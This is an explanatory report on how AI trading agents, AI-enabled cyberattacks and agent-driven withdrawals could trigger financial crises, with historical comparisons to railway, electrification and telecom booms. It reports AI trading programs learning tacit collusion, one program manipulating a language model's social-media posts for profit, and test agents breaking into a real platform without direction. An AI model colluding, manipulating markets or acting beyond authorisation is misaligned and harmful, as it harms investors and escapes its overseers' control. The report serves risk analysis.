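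The researchers then showed every model the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than it seemed. When language models did all the trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, did worst, and only 42% of its orders pushed the price in the right direction. The test was harsh because the comments told the models which estimate to trade on, nobody contradicted the comments, and there were no human bargain hunters to buy.

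In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) used three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three sold their whole position after a single fake headline. They did the same after reading a hoax press release from 2000 that had cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes.

Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made decisions the way these models had. With 400 agents, the fake headline crashed the market in every run. In another test, without a headline, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2%, the size of the 2010 crash, to 17.3%. The figure of 400 doesn't apply to real markets, because it depends on how much the other simulated investors could buy.

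These experiments have mostly used small, cheap models. If Ross and colleagues are right that more capable models act more alike, the strongest models of late 2026 could be more dangerous than the ones tested, though they may also be better at spotting a hoax.

Results from other simulations are mixed. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a simulation with up to 1,000 agents in which optimism spread until it produced bubbles. *Machine Spirits* (2026), an experiment with language models in asset markets, found that their behavior varied so much that it was hard to predict whether a bubble would form. None of the studies in the survey measured herding among AI agents trading in live markets.

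### Can trading algorithms learn to collude?

Traders can also act alike because they all profit more when they all trade less aggressively. The finance professors Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which a few well-informed traders used reinforcement learning, which improves a program by trial and error. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they still learned to earn more than they would have by competing.

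The economists found two ways this could happen. In some markets, each program learned to trade cautiously so that its orders didn't give away what it knew. If a price move looked like the result of aggressive trading, the other programs traded aggressively for a while too, which wiped out the extra profit and so discouraged any program from trying it. In other markets, the programs shared a learning flaw. After a few bad results from aggressive trading, they gave it up for good, even though it would have been profitable on average.

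Both kinds of collusion made prices less informative and the market less liquid, so an order of a given size moved the price further. Such collusion could therefore deepen a crash, though it would not start one. However, the programs learned over a huge number of rounds in a market whose rules never changed, and real markets rarely stay the same for that long.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which a trading program controlled a language model that posted on a simulated social network. The trading program learned to manipulate another program that traded on the mood of the posts, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

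### When every agent has the same fault

AI agents could also fail together because of a bad software update or a weakness that an attacker finds in a popular model. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, sets out a mathematical theory of such failures.

Suppose a firm runs 100 trading agents, each of which makes a disastrous trade on 1% of days. On average, one agent fails per day. If the failures are independent, only four or five agents fail even on the worst 1% of days. If the failures all come from a fault in a shared model, no agents fail on 99% of days and all 100 fail on the other 1%. The average is the same in both cases, so a firm that checks only its average error rate won't see the difference.

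A larger fleet helps only if the failures are independent. With 10,000 independent agents, about 1.3% fail on the worst 1% of days, but if the agents share a fault, all of them still fail on those days.

Agents that react to one another add a further risk. If each failing agent causes more than one other to fail on average, a single failure can spread through much of the fleet. Dividing agents into separate groups limits that spread but doesn't remove the shared fault. Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that copy one another more when markets are under stress. Such agents can start moving together even without a common shock.

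Nagaraj and Lee's main conclusion is that monitoring can't replace prevention when harm can't be undone. Prevention here means limiting how many agents depend on one model. The conclusion applies to markets because a completed trade is often hard to reverse. But the numbers in the monograph are illustrative, and it describes fitting the theory to real data as the central open problem.

### How much real trading does AI direct?

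For now, language models seem to decide only a small part of professional trading. In her June speech *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Four of the five most common uses of AI in finance are back-office tasks, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026).

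Ordinary investors may be moving faster. By late September, more than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for AI agents. Roberts reports that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day, while 华尔街见闻 calls these operations. That is about 200 a day for each account, so most are probably price checks and other steps that don't lead to a trade.

It is also unclear how freely the agents trade. 华尔街见闻 reports that by default they must ask their owner to approve each trade, while Roberts describes approval as optional. If most owners have to approve each trade, a sell-off would move at roughly human speed. Either way, the agents can use only the money in their own accounts.

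However, counting only the trades that AI places could understate its influence. If analysts at 50 funds ask the same model to explain a central bank announcement, their orders may be alike even though people place them. No survey shows how often that happens.

Regulators have become more worried. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026, he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

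### Would circuit breakers and leverage rules contain a crash?

Circuit breakers are rules that halt trading after a large price move. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20% they close until the next day. These halts occurred four times in March 2020. The largest one-day fall in November 2026 was 4.4%, well below the first limit. A separate rule for individual shares usually pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average.

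The five-second pause of 2010 is the best evidence that halts can work. Halts give people time to notice that a price makes no sense. But in Wang and Saxena's simulation, the pause for individual shares never started in 300 runs with the fake headline. The agents all sent their orders within one decision cycle, so the damage was probably done before the rule could take effect.

Controls on the agents themselves worked better. The crashes disappeared when Wang and Saxena added an automatic order freeze that took effect without waiting for the language model to answer, and loss limits that the model couldn't override. These controls are rare, at least in academic work. None of the 15 published designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes such a freeze, and none of the seven with public code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. Commercial systems may be safer. Robinhood, for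 example, lets customers cap how much an agent can trade at a time.

Loss limits can themselves cause problems if they work by selling. *Agentic Trading* (2026), another survey, lists the risk that many agents could reach their limits at the same time and all try to exit their positions. Portfolio insurance failed in much the same way in 1987.

Halts can backfire too, if investors rush to sell before one begins. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after it closed the market early on two days. Danielsson and Uthemann think AI could learn to anticipate halts and move its trades to other markets. American market-wide halts apply only during normal trading hours, but Robinhood plans to offer share trading around the clock, including weekends, if regulators approve. An agent selling overnight on a weekend would find few buyers.

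A halt gives investors time, but it doesn't help those who must sell as soon as trading resumes. Their number depends on leverage. American brokers can usually lend customers no more than half the price of the shares they buy, which limits leverage to two times. Robinhood has announced up to four times for trades within a single day. An agent trading only its owner's cash can lose all of it, but no lender can force it to sell. So a crash that started among small investors' agents would probably be sharp and short unless it reached funds that had borrowed more.

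Hedge funds are more dangerous because American law sets no general limit on their leverage. The brokers and banks that lend to them decide how much collateral to demand, and they usually ask for more when prices swing. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that an AI system could set these requirements too low in calm periods, encouraging funds to take larger positions.

Hedge funds were already making similar trades in several countries' government bond markets in 2026, often with a lot of borrowed money. The Bank of England's November report found that funds selling bonds to cut their leverage had helped push up French government bond yields. The effects on other markets were limited, but the Bank warned that in a severe crisis such selling could stop markets from working properly and spread stress to the banks that finance the funds.

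## Could AI-enabled cyberattacks or automated withdrawals start a run?

A run starts when people fear that they won't get their money if they wait. A cyberattack could cause that fear by stopping payments, and AI agents that manage people's money could withdraw it within seconds.

### How a computer failure becomes a shortage of cash

Banks pay one another from accounts at the central bank, and each relies on incoming payments to fund its outgoing ones. Suppose banks A, B and C each have $10 billion in these accounts, and each normally sends the other two $40 billion over the day. A cyberattack stops A from sending payments, but A can still receive them. Once B and C have each paid A $10 billion, A holds all $30 billion, and B and C cannot even pay each other.

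Banks that suspect trouble hold back payments, which leaves other banks short too. Something like this happened after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which damaged communications in lower Manhattan. The Federal Reserve lent banks about $45 billion on September 12, compared with well under $1 billion on a normal day, and payments soon recovered.

Damage to a bank's records is harder to repair. A bank that can't tell how much each customer has can't safely let anyone withdraw money, and customers of other banks may wonder whether their own balances are correct. According to Finextra's *ESRB warns cyber threats pose systemic risk*, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warned in an earlier report that destroyed, encrypted or altered data could turn a cyber incident into a crisis in this way.

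One failure can also hit many banks at once if they share a supplier. About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began at an outside company, and a few large providers outside the EU do much of the banks' computing, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). Most incidents are accidents. Of the 3,383 major technology incidents that EU financial firms reported in 2025, only about 10% were cybersecurity incidents, according to Solutions Magazine's *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%*.

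In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Estimates cited in the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) put the cost to the 500 largest American companies at more than $5 billion. The ESRB thinks AI will make such accidents more likely. AI finds software flaws so quickly that banks have less time to test repairs before installing them. Large suppliers can often afford better security than a small bank can, though.

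### Does the timing matter more than the attack?

*Cyber risk as systemic risk* (Danielsson, Fouché and Macrae, 2016) argues that a cyberattack could trigger a financial crisis but never be its root cause, which is excessive risk-taking by banks and investors. If a country's payment system failed for a few days in normal times, people would be annoyed but would expect someone to fix it. The same failure on October 1, 2008 could have started a panic, because people in Europe were already turning their deposits into cash, and Britain and the euro area may have been only hours from running out of banknotes.

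In his 2026 slides, Danielsson explains why an attack does more damage during a crisis. Officials and bank managers are already busy with it, and investors may take a late payment as a sign that the bank is insolvent. An attack on the payment system could also block the emergency loans a central bank would use to calm the panic.

Past incidents allow a partial test. The table includes some accidents, because an accidental payment failure causes the same shortage of cash as an attack would. It also includes the 2025 outage of TARGET, the euro area's main payment system, which CeFPro, a risk-management publisher, lists among the year's major disruptions.

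| Incident | What went wrong | Effect on the financial system |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of New York, 1985 | A software fault stopped it from delivering government bonds and collecting payment | The Fed lent it more than $20 billion overnight |
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | Thieves stole $81 million from the central bank | None |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Malicious software disrupted Ukrainian banks, then companies worldwide | Serious in Ukraine, little elsewhere |
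| ICBC's American broker, 2023 | An attack stopped it from settling government bond trades | Its Chinese parent supplied cash to cover its debts |
| TARGET, 2025 | Equipment failed for several hours | Late payments, including some wages and pensions |
| Binance, 2026 | Thieves stole about $6.3 billion of cryptocurrency | Cryptocurrency prices fell |

None of these incidents caused a financial crisis, which supports the claim that the financial system can absorb an attack in normal times. But no serious attack has yet hit during a crisis, so these incidents don't show what would happen then. Danielsson warns that officials may grow confident about attacks they have handled many times and then be surprised by the same attack in a crisis.

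Events in November 2026 came a little closer to testing this, when AI shares plunged and widespread outages hit Microsoft's platforms and several American federal agencies. Officials blamed most of the outages on technical faults, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). No financial crisis followed, but banks were not short of cash at the time.

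AI has weakened part of the 2016 argument. Danielsson and colleagues thought that only the largest countries had the resources to cause a crisis, and that thefts and breakdowns were too random to start one. If AI makes attacks cheap, many could succeed at about the same time and cause stress that one attack could not. The ESRB notes that financial stability has depended on attacks rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping.

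In the mildest of the ESRB's three hypothetical scenarios, criminals use AI to attack small banks and cryptocurrency firms. Only one bank fails, but customers of other small banks move their deposits to larger ones. Rating agencies also downgrade the small banks, which leads to more withdrawals. In the most severe scenario, a hostile state attacks payment and settlement systems while spreading false information. The ESRB does not estimate how likely either scenario is. Danielsson now accepts that a state could create the stress itself, for example by disabling a small bank before launching its main attack.

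### Has AI already raised the threat?

AI models have become more capable of carrying out cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests them on a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average, while the best models of spring 2026 could finish it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models, without a person directing them.

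Criminals have begun to use such tools too. In early November, Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected an unprecedented rise in incidents, though experts had not yet seen one. Three weeks later, Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reported that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

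On December 5, the FBI warned of a shift toward "largely automated cyberattacks". Its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), covers attacks since at least October on several kinds of critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. The notice is good evidence that the attacks are spreading, but weaker evidence that they endanger banks in particular.

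The largest theft of the autumn was from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, in late October. The FBI blamed North Korea. Binance froze withdrawals for more than two days, and customers withdrew a net $4.72 billion after it lifted the freeze, according to AsiaOne's *Binance clients pull $6b after hack as crypto world studies fallout* (2026).

How much AI contributed is in dispute. According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported on in November, the theft involved months of preparation, including sham job interviews, and the hijacking of an AI tool. Security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was one of Binance's own and that the other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, the theft is better evidence of the danger of giving an AI tool access to valuable systems than of AI's skill at breaking in. Banks that give AI agents access to payments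 could face the same problem.

Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply over the following day, according to dpa-AFX's *$6.3 Billion Binance Hack Shocks Crypto Markets* (2026), but there is no sign that the theft caused trouble at banks. Binance said net withdrawals were only 2.1% of its total holdings, according to CBS News' *Binance customers withdraw more than $4.6 billion after crypto heist* (2026). In mid-November, the ECB still said no cyber incident had become systemic in euro area banking.

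### What if AI agents move the deposits?

A bank run can already happen within a day or two without AI. On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology companies, announced a $1.8 billion loss on sales of its long-term bonds and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were about to withdraw another $100 billion when regulators closed the bank on March 10. The two amounts together were about 85% of its deposits. By comparison, customers withdrew about $17 billion from Washington Mutual over roughly ten days before it failed in 2008.

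Silicon Valley Bank was unusually vulnerable to a run. About 94% of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit on federal insurance, and many customers were young companies whose investors knew one another and told them to withdraw their money. At most banks, customers are harder to coordinate, and many never hear a rumor or don't bother to act on it.

AI agents could remove depositors' inertia. Suppose a small business keeps $400,000 at a bank, of which $150,000 is uninsured. A rumor suggests a 1% chance that the bank will fail, in which case uninsured depositors would lose 10%. The expected loss is $150, which a busy owner might ignore. An agent with permission to move the money could do so in seconds, so even a rumor that is probably false might trigger a withdrawal.

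Agents could also weaken a bank without any rumor, by moving deposits to accounts that pay more interest. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, deposits of 90 and capital of 10. Interest rates rise, and the assets would sell for 88, which is 2 less than the bank owes its depositors. If the depositors stay and accept 3 percentage points less interest than they could get elsewhere, the bank saves 2.7 a year and can cover the shortfall within a year, ignoring its running costs. If their agents all move the money, the bank has to sell its assets for 88 and can't pay the last 2, so each agent has a reason to leave before the others.

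There is little evidence yet that AI agents control bank deposits. Robinhood's agent accounts are for trading, and only about 0.5% of its customers had opened one by September. Barr's warning about agents that banks cannot verify suggests that some are already trying to use bank accounts, but no known bank run has involved agents.

Banks might instead start the first automated run. Danielsson says their treasury departments, which manage their cash, are already among the largest users of AI in banking. An AI system in one of these departments could stop lending to a troubled bank long before households noticed a problem. He adds that such a system is more likely to run if it predicts that official help will come too late.

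False rumors started runs long before AI. In 2019, WhatsApp messages falsely claimed that Britain's Metro Bank was about to fail, and customers in west London queued to empty their safe-deposit boxes. The bank had recently admitted a serious accounting error, which probably made the rumor easier to believe. In a 2025 study by the British research group Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper, about six in ten bank customers who saw AI-generated false stories about their bank's safety said they would probably move their money. People often don't do what they say they will in surveys, but such stories cost very little to produce.

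AI agents could also make runs less likely. A good agent might check a rumor against the bank's accounts and official statements before acting. It might also spread its owner's savings across several banks in advance, so that deposit insurance covers all of the money and the owner has little reason to run.

### What would stop a run?

Deposit insurance removes most customers' reason to run. It covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each American bank and €100,000 in the EU. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the American government protected even its uninsured depositors, to stop the run from spreading. But insurance doesn't help customers of a solvent bank that can't make payments because its computers are down.

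A central bank can lend to a bank that is short of cash if the bank has collateral ready. Silicon Valley Bank had pledged little to the Fed in advance and could not move more of its bonds there in time. In a policy note based on a December 2025 report for the ESRB's scientific advisers, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues suggest that central banks may have to lend much faster and to more kinds of institutions, perhaps with AI helping to manage the loans.

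They also think regulators may need to require banks to hold more cash and easily sold assets. International rules require large banks to hold enough of these to survive 30 days of stress, typically on the assumption that customers will withdraw 3% to 10% of household deposits and 40% of many uninsured company deposits. Silicon Valley Bank would have lost 85% of its deposits in two days if regulators had not closed it.

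Backup systems protect against failed payments unless they depend on the same supplier as the main system. The ECB told the largest euro area banks to prepare plans for the new threats by October 31, 2026, according to a European Union warning on AI and cyberattacks. It has also called for joint tests and for maps of who supplies whom, and suggested that people keep enough cash at home. Cash would have been useful in April 2025, when a blackout in Spain and Portugal stopped many card payments.

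Limits on payments can slow both thefts and runs. The FBI recommends containing attacks automatically and having people approve payments, according to Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026). But like trading halts, payment limits can backfire if customers rush to withdraw money before the limits take effect.

Binance's freeze did not lead to a larger run, perhaps because an exchange is supposed to keep its customers' coins and not lend them out. A bank lends out most of its deposits, and two days without payments would leave many customers unable to pay wages or rent. Delaying unusually large transfers by a few hours would do less harm and give the bank time to check whether the customer or an attacker had sent the order.

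## What do earlier technology booms show?

Companies have overbuilt railways, power networks and telephone systems before. Those booms usually hurt shareholders, but only some ended in a financial crisis. Whether a crisis followed depended more on who had borrowed than on how much companies had built.

### Is the AI boom unusually large?

In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues compared AI with earlier investment booms. By mid-2025, American spending on data centers and chip factories had reached about 1% of GDP, similar to the shale oil boom of the mid-2010s and half the rise in IT investment during the dot-com boom. The booms in Japanese commercial property in the 1980s and Australian mining in the 2000s were more than five times as large as the AI boom.

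The AI figure is already out of date. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* reports that Goldman Sachs's model implies about $765 billion of AI-related capital spending in 2026. That would be about 2.4% of American GDP if companies spent all of it in the United States, which is close to spending in the American railroad boom of the 1870s. Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, puts that spending at 2% to 3% of GDP.

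The size of a boom is a poor guide to the damage that follows, though. Aldasoro and colleagues found that GDP growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after a boom ended, and that the largest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, one of the smaller booms. Japan's banks had lent heavily against property, and its economy stayed sluggish for decades, according to The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts*. In Australia, large mining companies paid for much of the boom out of their profits, and the country did not have another recession until the pandemic.

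### Railways

Britain's railway mania began in 1843, when interest rates were low and railway profits were rising. Investors could buy a share by paying 10% of its price, and owed the rest once Parliament had approved the line and building began. Someone with £100 could therefore buy £1,000 of shares. If the shares fell by a tenth, the investor lost the £100, and the company could still demand the other £900.

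By late 1845, promoters were proposing 1,263 new railways in Britain. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) puts construction at 5.7% of GDP in 1846 and 6.7% in 1847. In 1843, two-thirds of the network's segments had no rival route. By 1850, fewer than a fifth of those segments still had no rival. Campbell and Turner compare the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because all of them might have done better if none had expanded, but any company that did not expand would have lost traffic to the others.

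The new railway lines were a poor investment. Promoters promised that a mile would cost about £20,000 to build and bring in £2,000 a year. According to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), a mile usually cost £30,000 to £40,000 and brought in £1,000 to £1,500. Yearly revenue was therefore 2.5% to 5% of the building cost instead of the promised 10%, before the company paid for coal and staff. Railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Fraud by the promoter George Hudson and others hid some of the losses for a while, but Odlyzko concludes that overbuilding caused the losses.

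Railway lenders did much better than shareholders. Parliament let railways borrow only about a quarter of their capital, so shareholders took the losses first. In 1850 the average dividend on ordinary shares was 1.83%. Railway bonds and preference shares (which receive a fixed dividend before ordinary shares) paid 5% on average with essentially no defaults (Odlyzko 2024, *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation*).

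Britain had a banking crisis in October 1847, but railways were only part of the cause. Harvests had failed in 1846, and merchants bet that grain would stay expensive. When the price fell in the summer of 1847, more than fifty corn merchants failed, along with many firms that had lent to them, according to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The Royal Bank of Liverpool and several other banks then closed. The law limited how many notes the Bank of England could issue without gold to back them, but on October 25 the government promised to protect the Bank if it broke the limit. The panic ended almost at once, and the Bank never had to exceed the limit, according to *The ghost of crises past, present and future* (Huang and Thomas, 2016).

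The slump in building did more lasting harm. Total investment rose from 5% of GDP in 1844 to 13% in 1847, then fell by half, and unemployment doubled. The country kept a national rail network three times its previous length.

British investors became wary of railway shares, so the promoters of the next big boom, in the 1860s, used more debt. Odlyzko describes how contractors and finance houses found ways around the borrowing limits and hid the extra debt in opaque accounts. In May 1866 the finance house Overend, Gurney collapsed, and the government again had to free the Bank of England from its limit on issuing notes. A second crash followed in 1867, when investors discovered how much debt some of the large railways had been hiding.

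American railroads borrowed more than British ones from the start. In September 1873, Jay Cooke & Company failed after it could not sell enough of the Northern Pacific Railway's bonds. Its failure set off a panic that closed the New York Stock Exchange for ten days, and a long depression followed. American and British railways used much the same technology, but when American lines earned too little, their bondholders and bankers took losses that in Britain had fallen mostly on shareholders.

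### Electrification in the 1920s

The share of American homes with electricity rose from about a third in 1920 to about two-thirds in 1930. At the peak, electric utilities spent roughly 1% of GDP a year on construction, and they raised much of the money by selling bonds to the public.

Much of the danger came from the holding companies that owned the utilities. Suppose a utility owns power plants worth 100 and owes 50. A holding company buys all the utility's shares for 50, borrowing half the money. A second holding company then buys all the first one's shares for 25, again borrowing half. The owners at the top have put in 12.5 and control plants worth 100, and the three companies together owe 87.5. If the plants lose an eighth of their value, the top company is worth nothing.

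Samuel Insull ran the best-known of these pyramids, and its main company failed in 1932. Between 1929 and 1936, 53 utility holding companies with $1.7 billion of securities went into bankruptcy or receivership. Most of the utilities at the bottom kept supplying power, because customers kept paying their bills. In 1935, Congress passed a law to break up the pyramids.

The BIS includes electrification among the technology booms that ended in recession. Share prices fell 89% between 1929 and 1932, thousands of banks failed, and American output shrank by more than a quarter. But bank runs, falling prices and the gold standard explain most of the Great Depression's depth, so the Depression is weak evidence about technology booms. The pyramids of utility holding companies are better evidence, because they show how modest debts at each level can add up.

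### The telecom boom

The telecom bust is the closest precedent for the data-center buildout, because it left lenders with expensive equipment that few customers needed yet. According to *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), new technology and new regulation set off the boom in 1997, and forecasts of demand turned out to be badly wrong. Industry executives often repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko estimated that it was doubling about once a year. At the rate executives claimed, traffic would grow nearly 160-fold in two years, rather than fourfold.

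The American Prospect, citing the *New York Times*, reported that companies had spent $35 billion in two years laying 100 million miles of optical fiber worldwide. In June 2001, only 5% of the fiber in the ground was in use, according to Deseret News. That figure overstates the waste, because most of the cost of a cable is digging the trench, and a company that is already digging may sensibly add spare fiber. But prices did collapse. The price of one long-haul connection fell from $590,000 a year in 2001 to $194,000 in 2002, according to the Richmond Fed.

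### Loans to customers and false accounts

Telephone equipment makers had lent customers money to buy their equipment. In 2000 Lucent, the largest American maker, had promised customers about $8 billion in financing, roughly a quarter of its yearly sales. It agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young wireless carrier that filed for bankruptcy in April 2001 owing Lucent about $700 million. When such customers failed, Lucent lost the money it had lent them and their future purchases, and its shares fell about 99% from their peak.

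Carriers also sold network capacity to one another. If two carriers each sold the other $100 million of capacity, each could record $100 million of revenue at once and spread the cost of its purchase over 20 years, at $5 million a year. Both would report $95 million of extra profit that year, although neither had gained any cash overall. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fiber network, made many such swaps. Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, had to disentangle many swaps and leases between carriers to trace how the American long-distance networks grew.

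WorldCom, a long-distance carrier, went further and broke the law. It recorded the fees it paid to use other companies' lines as investments in equipment. A $100 million fee should have cut that year's profit by $100 million, but if the company called it an investment and wrote it off over ten years, profit would fall by only $10 million. WorldCom's false entries eventually totaled about $11 billion. As with the railways, the fraud hid the losses from lenders for a time, and carriers that kept honest accounts failed too.

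### Who lost money, and why banks survived

Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July with the largest American bankruptcy until Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. WorldCom alone accounted for 76% of the high-yield bonds that defaulted in the third quarter of 2002, according to Altman, a finance professor at New York University. About 12.8% of all high-yield bonds defaulted that year. Holders of defaulted bonds recovered about 25 cents on the dollar on average, and only 16 cents on telecom bonds.

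In 2001, PBS reported an estimate of $500 billion for the telecom industry's debt, and InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* reported $650 billion, about 6% of American GDP. Both described fears of a banking disaster like the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, when hundreds of American mortgage lenders failed. No such disaster followed, and only 15 American banks failed in 2001 and 2002 combined.

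Banks had lent $83.8 billion to the riskier telecom companies since 1998, according to InvestmentNews' *Dot-bombs rock economy, roil investors*, but many banks had shared the loans. Holders of defaulted bank loans recovered about 52 cents on the dollar in 2002, because banks usually get paid before bondholders. At that rate, lenders would have lost about $40 billion if every one of the telecom loans had defaulted, compared with the roughly $74 billion that American commercial banks earned in 2001 alone.

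Mutual funds held many of the telecom bonds. A fund that owned WorldCom's bonds passed the loss on to its investors, who lost money but could not go bankrupt from owning the fund. The Federal Reserve also cut its policy rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, which kept people buying houses and cars.

The Nasdaq index, which included most of the new technology companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. An estimated 250,000 telecom workers lost their jobs in 2001, according to PBS, but that year's recession was short and shallow.

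Other companies bought the networks cheaply. Caslon Analytics cites an OECD estimate that American companies sold more than $30 billion of international telecom infrastructure for $4 billion. A Singaporean company bought about 60% of Global Crossing for $250 million. The new owners could profit at prices that had ruined the builders. Much of the fiber later carried video and cloud computing.

### The contrast with housing

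The housing bust did far more damage than the dot-com bust, though its initial losses were smaller. Nasdaq companies lost about $5 trillion of market value in the dot-com bust. In April 2008, the IMF estimated that losses on American home loans and the securities based on them would be about $565 billion, roughly a ninth as much.

Mortgage losses fell on institutions that had little capital and had to renew their borrowing every few days. At the end of 2007, the investment bank Lehman Brothers had assets of $691 billion, about 31 times its capital of $22.5 billion, so a fall of just over 3% in their value would have wiped out that capital. When other firms doubted the value of its property and mortgage assets, they stopped renewing its short-term loans, and it failed within days. Lenders could not tell which of its rivals had similar losses, so they largely stopped lending to all of them.

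| Boom | Size at the peak | Main financing | Fall in prices | Banks | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Construction 6.7% of GDP | Shares bought in installments, and some bonds | Railway shares, 64% | Several failed, mostly over grain | Unemployment doubled |
| American electrification, 1920s | Utility construction about 1% of GDP | Bonds and holding-company debt | All shares, 89% | Thousands failed, mostly for other reasons | Great Depression |
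| Dot-com and telecom, 1990s | IT investment just under 5% of GDP | Shares, high-yield bonds, bank and supplier loans | Nasdaq, 78% | 15 failed in two years | Eight-month recession |
| American housing, 2000s | Homebuilding about 6.5% of GDP | Mortgages, many held by leveraged institutions | House prices, about 27% | Nearly 500 failed | Worst recession since the 1930s |

Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor tested the role of debt on a much larger sample in *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), using share prices, house prices and bank lending for 17 advanced economies since 1870. They counted an episode as a bubble when prices rose well above their trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years. They also checked whether bank lending had grown unusually fast relative to GDP before the recession that followed.

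Share bubbles without a lending boom made little difference to the recessions that followed. When a share bubble came with a lending boom, output per person five years later was roughly 4% lower than after an ordinary recession. After a housing bubble with a lending boom, it was roughly 8% lower. At today's American incomes, 4% is about $3,700 a person each year.

These are averages over a few episodes of each kind, and lending may grow fastest in economies that already have other weaknesses. The economists also measured credit by bank lending, but much of AI's debt is in bonds and private credit funds. An AI bubble could therefore look harmless by their measure even if the funds had borrowed from banks.

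### How well does AI fit?

The circular deals look similar to Lucent's loans to its customers. Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee for the Ohio campus equals about a third of its annual sales at the early 2026 pace, a larger share than Lucent's customer financing made up of its own sales. But Lucent's customers drew on its loans to buy equipment, whereas Nvidia pays only if tenants fail. Nvidia is also much more profitable than Lucent was.

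The race to build AI infrastructure resembles the railway mania. In both, companies relied increasingly on debt, and managers could see that everyone was expanding too fast. British railways of the 1860s are probably the closest match for today's special purpose vehicles, because their promoters also kept debt out of investors' sight after easier sources of money ran short.

Hyperscalers have large profits from other businesses, unlike most of the companies that laid fiber, but many neoclouds and AI developers depend on new loans or new investors, as Global Crossing did. Aldasoro and colleagues also note that companies buying IT for their own use drove the dot-com boom, while the companies that produce IT are driving this one. Fewer companies therefore account for the spending, and it could have a large effect if a few of them changed their plans.

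AI chips lose value much faster than fiber or railroad track, so a bust would leave buyers with less to reuse, but the glut would also clear sooner. A telecom company using 5% of its fiber would have needed more than four years to fill the rest with traffic doubling every year, and better equipment kept increasing how much each fiber could carry. Many surplus AI chips would be obsolete by then, which would help owners of newer chips and hurt lenders who had accepted the old ones as collateral.

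According to EconoFact, people and companies have also adopted AI faster than earlier computing technologies. Customers rented most AI chips in 2026, whereas most fiber was unused in 2001. This demand is the strongest reason to expect a milder outcome, but it doesn't guarantee one. Internet traffic kept growing quickly throughout the telecom bust, and carriers still went bankrupt because prices fell faster than traffic rose.

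AI's lenders look more like those of the telecom boom than those of the housing boom. Most of the known debt is held by investors with far less leverage than Lehman had. The main uncertainty is about the hedge funds and the banks' credit lines, which regulators know less about.

### Why these cases cannot give a probability

Historians write about the railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com boom because they ended badly. The BIS chose as precedents booms that attracted more money than commercial returns could justify, so it's no surprise that all of them ended in a downturn. Other booms turned out well. British investors committed more than 8% of GDP to railways at the peak of the 1830s boom and earned better returns than they could have found elsewhere.

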